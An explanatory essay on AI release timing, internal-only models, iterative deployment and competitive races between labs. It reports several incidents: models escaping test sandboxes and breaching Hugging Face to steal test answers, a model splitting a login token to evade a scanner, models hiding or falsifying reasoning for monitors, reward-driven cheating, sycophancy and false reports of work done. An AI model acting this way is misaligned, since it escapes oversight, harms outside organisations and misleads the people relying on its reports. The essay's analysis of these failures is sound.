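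Anthropic relies on automatic monitoring to catch what the first review misses. The monitoring found that the model tried to get round a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 of its responses to staff, for instance by searching for login details that nobody had given it. In fewer than two in a million, it put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, apparently just to show it to a colleague. Anthropic added controls to prevent such leaks.

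Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced its release to Project Glasswing's members on 7 April, though a few outside partners had tried it earlier. Until then, Anthropic's published risk assessments had covered no model stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. The wait was short by past standards, as OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Anthropic held the first Claude for about a year. But labs now improve their models much faster, so outsiders can miss more progress in six weeks than they once did.

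For Model 2, the gap has no planned end. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) gives the scores from Anthropic's August risk report. On a test of 449 real research problems from the company, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model that selected customers could use. Anthropic estimated that a model that could replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead, with a wide margin of error. The research test may not be very precise either, because the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5. Model 2 was probably better than anything outsiders had, but these figures don't show by how much.

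"Internal" can also cover far more people than the lab's employees. 吕 reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, a software setting meant only for internal use accidentally switched off the filters that stop Anthropic's models from giving dangerous biological information. This affected about 50,000 outside contractors and some 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off the logs, so Anthropic's normal monitoring did not detect the problem for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

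### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) found no sign that they had a wider aim. The models also used four accounts on four other services without permission.

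The activity lasted about four and a half days and left a record of about 17,600 actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity on its own side, but Hugging Face was already containing the damage when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the models were its own.

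A week later OpenAI added that the prototype was for internal research only and was never intended for release. The company has since deactivated and encrypted it. So a model not meant for customers helped to harm another company. The incident is weaker evidence about everyday internal deployment, because the models had reduced safeguards and instructions to attack software. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, so the harm did not come from the unreleased model alone.

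After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic might have taken longer to look without that disclosure. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents had escaped from a test environment the previous weekend. The improvements OpenAI made after July had not prevented the escape.

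Milder incidents have also happened in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or accessed paywalled data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases did very little harm.

### The case for internal-only models

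*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. The two main technical reasons they gave were that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for a higher score, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

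Employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problems can be solved, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use. The sources were two dozen anonymous people, too few to show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees. But OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which makes the technical worry more credible.

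Internal-only use would reduce misuse by customers, since criminals would have no access to the model. It would also slow the spread of dangerous abilities, because rival companies could not train models on its answers. The public could still benefit from the results. Mills mentions that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can read and use the proof without having the model. A lab could do the same in medicine or engineering and sell the results, though customers would have to accept the lab's choice of problems.

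The main objection, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, is that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model's behaviour can be more dangerous inside the lab than outside, because staff give it access to valuable code and training systems, and sometimes the means to affect later models. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use.

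Outsiders would also have fewer chances to find faults. The UK's AI Security Institute found misbehaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own tests had missed, and millions of users find problems that no tester thought of. A lab can publish long reports on its internal models, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside evaluators working within the lab could partly make up for this, but they would still see far fewer kinds of use than the public does.

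If only two or three companies could use the best models, their executives would have the power to decide which diseases to study, which software to protect and which industries to enter. Hugging Face faced a small version of this imbalance when it investigated the attack with open models weaker than the ones that had attacked it. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) considered the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to defend. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, similarly argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

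This argument works best for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to repair their systems. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

### Faster research and the 14-day wait

A lab can keep making progress with a model it withholds from the public. In August, while OpenAI was delaying Astra, Anthropic was using Model 2 to write code and generate data. If a withheld model speeds up research, the lab may move further ahead of what outsiders can see. In the most extreme version, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each model builds a better successor with little or no human help.

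So far, AI seems to have sped up Anthropic's research much less than the amount of code it writes suggests. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, and engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Yet in August, according to 吕, Anthropic judged that AI had less than doubled the overall speed of its research. Writing code is only part of research, and researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

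On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff may still use the model for other work during the wait, such as safety research. The limit is a voluntary step towards laws that he proposes. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes his argument that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives human researchers more time to study it.

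The wait does little to slow the lab's research as long as each new model is only somewhat better than the last, because researchers can keep using the old one. Suppose a new model would let them work 10% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they would do 14 days' work instead of 15.4, which would set them back less than a day and a half. If the new model doubled their speed, the delay would set them back a week. The rule therefore has more effect as models become more useful for research, which is also when the danger that Amodei describes is greatest.

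Lifland (2026) estimated the total effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. If the lab kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Lifland thought the 14-day rule was worth having, partly as practice for longer waits.

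The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was much less impressed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would lead to a system that Anthropic could no longer stop, and that no progress happened during each 14-day wait. The rule would then delay that system by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks that a company that believes it may be heading for disaster should stop without waiting for its rivals. Amodei argues in the essay that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

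The start date of the 14 days also poses a practical problem. Anthropic's staff widely used early versions of Mythos Preview during its development. If the wait starts only when training ends, researchers could already have used an unfinished version for weeks, unless Anthropic applies the rule to unfinished versions too.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. He told Bloomberg that the company would release no product and do no other work until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The founders wanted to protect their research from the pressure to ship products and compete for customers. Advocates of the lean startup method would consider this plan very risky, because the company would spend years on one product without feedback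 from its intended users.

By November 2025 Sutskever had become less sure of the plan. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw the advantage of staying out of day-to-day competition, but gave two reasons why the company might release something earlier. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he saw value in letting people see the effects of the most powerful AI. He had come to think that people find it very hard to imagine such systems from descriptions, so companies and governments would prepare properly only after seeing them work. The original plan already involved releasing superintelligence gradually, he said, but he was now reconsidering how powerful the first release should be.

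## Learning from users after release

On reconsidering, Sutskever came close to a view that OpenAI has held for years. Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive models and uses what happens in the world to improve the next model and its safeguards. This is the closest that frontier labs come to Ries's build-measure-learn loop, although OpenAI defends it as a way to make AI safe as well as to make good products. According to Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that a company achieves both by letting real users try its product and seeing where it breaks.

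### The case for iterative deployment

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that a lab can learn how to make its next system safe by watching how people use the current one. This argument rests on the belief that AI improves gradually. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do mental work at least as well as people, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, a lab could learn little about the dangerous system from the weaker ones before it. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with AGI as one point along the way.

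People also use models in ways that no tester thought of. Mollen (2025) explains in *LLMs beyond the lab* why laboratory tests can't replace experience of real use. Testers mostly look for abilities they already know about. A model that does well on their questions may do badly once it is part of a larger system of people and software. A test meant to measure fairness, for example, may not actually measure it. Some effects, such as lost jobs, cannot show up in any test of a model on its own.

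OpenAI also argues that society copes better with a series of small changes than with one large one. Its *Our principles* (April 2026) adds that people need time to understand each new level of ability and fit it into their lives. Altman reasoned similarly in 2022, when he released a chat window before GPT-4. But he told Senra that he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the software business quickly, and it did not. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) reports that he now thinks companies need much longer, because they have to change their budgets, rules and jobs before they can make good use of a model. Altman welcomes the delay because it makes the change smoother. But it also means a lab can release several more models before society has adjusted to the first, which weakens this part of the argument.

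The remaining premise is that a small release limits the damage from each mistake. Mollen cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who argues that a small, closely watched trial causes fewer problems and lets developers correct them early and cheaply. OpenAI accepts that this has limits. It wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might give the model only to trusted users, or keep the model internal and release tools the model had made. It has since restricted GPT-6 Cyber to trusted users.

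### Objections to learning in public

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, collected several objections to OpenAI's argument. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time. Updates to ChatGPT usually fit that description, but a new frontier model may not. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Astra was its first model with Critical hacking abilities, so people's use of weaker models provided only limited evidence about the dangers of releasing it.

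Mistakes also do more harm as models improve. Altman argues that OpenAI has built something that people in 2015 would have considered close to AGI, that the disaster some of them predicted has not happened, and that they should revise their forecasts. The absence of disaster is reasonable evidence about the models released so far, but much weaker evidence about more capable ones. He acknowledged to Senra that the work gets harder from here, because the best models will soon be as smart as the smartest people. On 2 September, the day before OpenAI released Astra, he warned that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He still maintains that nobody can solve the problem while cut off from the real world.

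Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was coming to treat concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and would "otherwise, just keep shipping". His example was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released cautiously in 2019. OpenAI had attributed that caution to its old belief in a sudden jump, but Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that nobody had based the decision on such a belief. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered iterative deployment already. OpenAI has since moved some way towards his account. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, the company still considers the fears about GPT-2 overblown but now credits the episode with leading to its strategy of iterative deployment.

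A release can also push rivals to hurry, as ChatGPT pushed Google, and then every lab has less time to learn from each step.

Other critics object that the public never agreed to take part. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". An opinion article in The Hill compared it to a hypothetical drug company selling a medicine with known safety problems so that people could get used to it. The comparison is too harsh for most changes to a chatbot, which can do far less harm than a bad drug and can be reversed within days. But people in a drug trial know they are in one and researchers follow up on what happens to them, while ChatGPT's users usually have neither protection.

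Mollen shows how hard it would be to add these safeguards. People cannot consent to a test they don't know about, and they cannot easily refuse one if their employer or a government office has adopted the model. A lab cannot compensate people if it does not know whom it has harmed, and it often cannot tell which users are children or ill. University researchers generally have to follow ethical rules when they experiment on people, but companies often do not. People who open a ChatGPT account have at least accepted its terms, but the model can also harm people who have not, such as the targets of scams written with it.

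### ChatGPT and Claude Code as experiments

OpenAI learned more about demand from the research preview of ChatGPT than from anything it had done before. Altman told Stratechery that the company chose the name no more than a day before the launch. Users then overloaded the servers every day. Traffic fell each night and people at the company decided the excitement was over, but the next day's peak was higher. By the fifth day, Altman recognised the pattern from startups he had watched at Y Combinator. He thinks launching with a model weaker than GPT-4 helped, because GPT-4 would have attracted even more users when the engineers could barely keep the service running.

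This was a very good test of whether people wanted to talk to a model. It was less rigorous than the Italian researchers' scientific method, because nothing in Altman's account suggests that OpenAI had decided beforehand what would count as failure. At first, the company was also poorly prepared to measure what users did. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues, who had judged earlier releases by how impressive the technology was, could not see why usage mattered.

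A lab's own staff can be the first users of a product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began as an internal prototype and became popular with the company's engineers before Anthropic released it as a research preview in February 2025. The engineers were good early users because they wrote software all day and could immediately tell the developers what was wrong. But they knew far more about AI models than most customers would. Their enthusiasm was good evidence that other programmers would want the tool, but weaker evidence that people in other jobs would.

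### How feedback reaches the next version

After a release, a lab gets several kinds of information from users and uses each one differently:

| Feedback | What the lab can learn from it | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What people ask for, and how often conversations go wrong | New safeguards, tests and features |
| Ratings | Whether a user liked a particular answer | Rewards in training |
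| A/B tests | Which of two versions users prefer on average | Choosing which version to release |
| Retention | How many people come back the next day or week | Product goals and choosing between versions |
| Complaints | What bothers people enough to write about it | Quick repairs and withdrawals |
| Incident reports | How a model got round a rule, step by step | New tests, further training and monitoring |

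User ratings can affect the model's weights most directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning scores each answer by combining several reward signals. These include whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like such answers. The lab must decide how much each signal counts, and a poor choice can change the model's behaviour everywhere.

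A lab can miss a problem recorded in its logs if nobody searches for it. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. After August, staff analysed a sample and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be 560,000 people.

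Incident reports are slower to produce, but a lab can learn much more from each one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods and was used by a limited group inside the company. In one task, users told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the rules of the public benchmark it was working on, which required participants to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment, got out and published the result. In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using a login token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

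Earlier models had given up at such barriers, so OpenAI's tests had not covered this behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When staff replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the several weeks before publishing the account.

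This is some of the best evidence for iterative deployment. A few people found the problem that OpenAI's tests had missed, and OpenAI corrected it before giving more people access. Still, the small release did not stop every mistake from spreading. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but others had already seen the model's method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one of those entries while another company was testing the model. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day before it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Those models had also escaped from a test environment, so the lessons from its staff's experience had not made all of OpenAI's test environments secure.

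### The sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025, user feedback helped make GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or their real interests. OpenAI was updating the model with several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent information, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

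An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A blunt answer scores 0.80 for quality and 0.50 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.75 for quality and 0.80 for approval. On quality alone, the blunt answer wins. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the scores become:

Blunt: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74

Flattering: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.76

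Training would now make the flattering answer more likely, even though it is the worse one. The result flips once approval makes up more than about 14% of the total. If two separate changes each added 10%, either one would look safe when tested alone, because at 10% the blunt answer still wins by 0.770 to 0.755. Together they would favour the flattering answer, and a lab that tested them only one at a time would not find out.

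The combined update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, thought that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on its measurements over the impressions of these few experts. A/B tests seem to help many startups, but the users in this one were judging a model that had learned to please them.

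The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even an A/B test on one user in a thousand would have involved half a million people.

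OpenAI then changed its rules for releases. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch, as safety problems already could, even when the only evidence is an expert's judgement and the A/B tests look good. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce small updates along with their known faults. It also planned to let volunteers, who would know they were taking part in a test, try some versions early.

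### Daily return and the choice of version

Hill and Valentino-DeVries later published details that make the decision look worse. OpenAI's engineers had built many versions of the update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version called HH internally was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI's own account had listed "usage patterns" among what it measures in A/B tests, but had not mentioned that people returned to this version more often.

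The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem in HH. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the employees are right, a new test would solve only part of the problem, because OpenAI had heard the warning and released HH anyway. The reporting does not establish how much weight OpenAI gave in that decision to whether users came back daily, compared with their stated preferences.

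The rollback only partly undid the problem, because OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was among "the last couple of" updates Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. A flattering model therefore remained the default until August. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, which suggests that OpenAI could have had one in time.

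The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and at least one person had begun confiding in ChatGPT before the April update. But this harm is far more serious than the silly compliments that users were mocking online, and it took much longer to become known.

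### Protests over the loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding, creative writing and other tasks.

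Even so, many users were angry. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In October, Altman announced that the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers can now choose its personality. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the model's remaining users protested again, although OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

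The protests over GPT-4o's removal showed OpenAI that people were attached to the model, which most founders would take as proof that they had made something people want. But OpenAI needed other evidence to find out whether the attachment was good for its users. Some probably had good reasons to want the model back, such as a writing style they liked or comfort during a hard time, but someone who had become dependent on constant praise would protest just as loudly.

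The company also had a commercial reason to listen to users. In October 2025 Turley told staff that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson defended measuring whether people return, saying that they come back to useful products. That is often true, but people also returned more often to HH.

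### Which problems users notice

Users notice at once when a program crashes, a feature is missing or a model refuses a reasonable request, and they have reason to complain. Altman lists unnecessary refusals among the things OpenAI learns about from wide use. Public complaints can also reveal problems that an A/B test missed. Someone who receives a compliment during a test may just enjoy it, but once HH was public, people could compare their conversations and see that ChatGPT was flattering everyone.

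Harm that develops slowly is much harder to see. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how emotional use of ChatGPT affects people, partly by following 981 people for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because lonely people may use it more. But a lab that judges a version by how many users return each day would count their heavy use as a success.

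A test of ordinary size can also miss rare harm. Suppose a new version raised the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. In an A/B test with 10,000 people on each version, about seven people on the old version and eight on the new one would show such signs, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 800 million users, the same increase would affect 112,000 more people. A lab would need about 600,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI has enough users for that, but its staff would have to know what to look for.

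Only users rate a product, so ratings miss the harm it does to other people. A criminal who gets a working attack from a model would rate the response highly, and the company attacked has no way to rate it. Hugging Face could report what OpenAI's models had done only because its security team noticed the intrusion. Many smaller organisations would not have noticed, and those that did might not have known whom to tell.

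Training on user feedback can make deception worse when users don't notice it. Suppose a coding agent falsely reports that it has tested a program. If the program seems to work, the user gives a high rating, and training on that rating rewards the false report along with the code. The risk grows as models are given tasks that last for days, because few people will check every step. OpenAI's long-running model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. A model that left this out could have received a better rating from anyone who looked only at the finished work.

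## How rivals and governments affect the timing

A lab that spends another month testing a model gives its rivals a month to release theirs. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) treats this as a race between two labs. In Qi's model, competition leads to a release far earlier than would be best for society, and earlier than either lab would choose without a rival.

### A race between two labs

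Both labs start work at time 0, and each chooses a time t at which to release. The quality of a lab's AI model, q(t), improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The harm it does to society falls as its quality rises. The lab that releases first gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. If they release at the same moment, each gets half. A lab's profit is:

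profit = e^(−rt) · v(q(t)) · s

Here v(q) is the value customers place on a model of quality q, s is the lab's market share, and r is the discount rate, which makes later profits worth less. A lab that waits has a better product, but it earns money later and may lose the larger share to its rival. The formula omits harm to other people because the lab does not pay for it.

In Qi's worked example, quality is 1 − e^(−t), value equals quality, the discount rate r is 0.1, and the first lab to release gets a share α of 70%. A lab without a rival would release at 2.40, when e^(−0.1t) · (1 − e^(−t)) reaches its maximum of 0.715. A lab whose rival has already released should also wait until 2.40, when it earns 30% of that maximum, or 0.21. A lab that releases first at time t earns 70% of the same expression, which passes 0.21 at about t = 0.38, so after that going first earns more than going second.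 If one lab then plans to release at 1.00, the other will aim for 0.99, the first will move to 0.98, and so on until they reach 0.38.

To find the best date for society, Qi subtracts the harm, (1 − q)², and ignores which lab gets the customers. For each lab, the amount to maximise is:

welfare = e^(−0.1t) · [q/2 − (1 − q)²]

It peaks at a release date of 2.64. Quality is then 0.93, compared with 0.32 at the competitive date, and the harm is about 90 times smaller. Most of the gap between the two dates comes from rivalry, since a lab without a rival would wait until 2.40 even though it would ignore the harm completely.

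Qi concludes that both labs release at time 0.38, but this does not follow from the formula. If both released then, each would earn only 0.15, and either could earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. One lab should therefore release early and the other late, which is less bad for society because only one model is rushed.

The assumption that waiting makes a model safer is also doubtful. Claude Mythos Preview became more dangerous as Anthropic trained it, because it got better at hacking. Extra time reduces the risk only if a lab uses it for testing and safeguards, so the assumption fits a lab that has finished training and is deciding how long to test.

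### Whether the first lab keeps its customers

Qi chose the 70% share for illustration and did not estimate it from data. The result depends heavily on it, as the same formula shows with other shares:

| Share of the lab that releases first | Date of first release | Quality at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 52% | 1.44 | 0.76 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 |

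Even a small advantage brings the release forward a lot, but a large one is needed to bring it anywhere near 0.38.

ChatGPT is the best evidence that releasing first can give a lab an advantage that lasts for years. Google had held back its own chatbot, and ChatGPT later grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to about 800 million that autumn, even though several good chatbots were available by then.

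Other evidence suggests that customers are easier to win over. A company that uses a model through an API can switch to a different lab without rebuilding its whole product, although it has to check that the new model works as well. Anthropic released its first Claude months after ChatGPT and still became one of the leading labs. OpenAI does not seem to think its users are locked in. According to Qi, Altman declared an internal "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products.

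A temporary lead is worth much less than a permanent one. Suppose one unit of time is a year, and the first lab holds 70% of the market for one year and 50% after that. With a discount rate of 0.1, its average share over time is about 52%. The first release then comes at about 1.44 years, which is still too early but much later than 0.38. Frontier labs now overtake each other within months, so a lead in ability may not last even a year. But executives who think the next release will settle who wins will hurry even if they are wrong.

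### What labs do about each other's releases

Qi's main evidence for the race is that labs release models at about the same time. xAI's Grok 4.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 all came out between 12 and 24 November 2025. These close dates support Qi's model less than they seem to, because its formula predicts one early release and one late one.

Releases also coincide more often by chance as labs release more models. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Almost any model a rival launched in those weeks would have come within a week or two of one of Google's. Labs can also release more often because they can now improve a model through tuning, without a new pretraining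 run.

The changes labs make in response to rivals are better evidence. Qi cites unnamed industry sources who described models going out "without a lot of holding time" and managers overruling employees who asked for delays. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's commitment to pause training or delay a release when its safety measures fell behind a model's abilities. Kaplan explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other labs kept going.

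The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

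The reasoning is that strict safeguards also block legitimate work, and they achieve little if criminals can simply use another model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 60%. OpenAI could then argue for lowering its own figure to 70%. If a third lab then released one that stopped 40%, OpenAI could argue for 50%. The least careful frontier lab would set the minimum for the others, which would always have to stay above it. The requirement not to increase overall risk could prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that requirement.

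Amodei thinks competition can also push labs toward responsible practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens, but objects that Anthropic also pushes other labs to build more powerful models faster, and that it could encourage better practices from second place.

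### Proposals to slow down together

In Qi's example, if both labs agreed to wait until 2.40, each would earn 0.36 instead of 0.21, and society would get nearly all of the possible benefit. But a lab that trusted its rival to wait could release just before 2.40 and earn 0.50. The labs therefore need a way to check on each other, or an authority that can punish whoever breaks the agreement.

By late 2026 the heads of the leading labs at least agreed that they should slow down. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in model capabilities so that work on preventing risks could catch up. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. The same month, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking all frontier labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties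 could verify. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported in October that Altman had briefed employees on three proposals the industry was discussing, and predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree would be very hard.

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. He wants labs to agree on "common limits", based partly on their models' loss, and to promise not to cross the first limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that labs would also agree on how to test models and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not specify the first limit.

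Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, developed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

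The essay used OpenAI's experience to support its argument for shared rules. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it as saying that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The essay gave no figure for this effect, and OpenAI still released new models that month. It also didn't specify who would check that labs obeyed the limits or what would happen to a lab that did not.

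In a plan published the same day, Amodei calls on Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside each lab with access like an employee's. A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without enough human involvement, and other rules would control the overall pace of frontier AI development. The government could block training it considered too risky. A law like this would remove much of the reason to race, because a lab that waited would know its rivals had to wait too.

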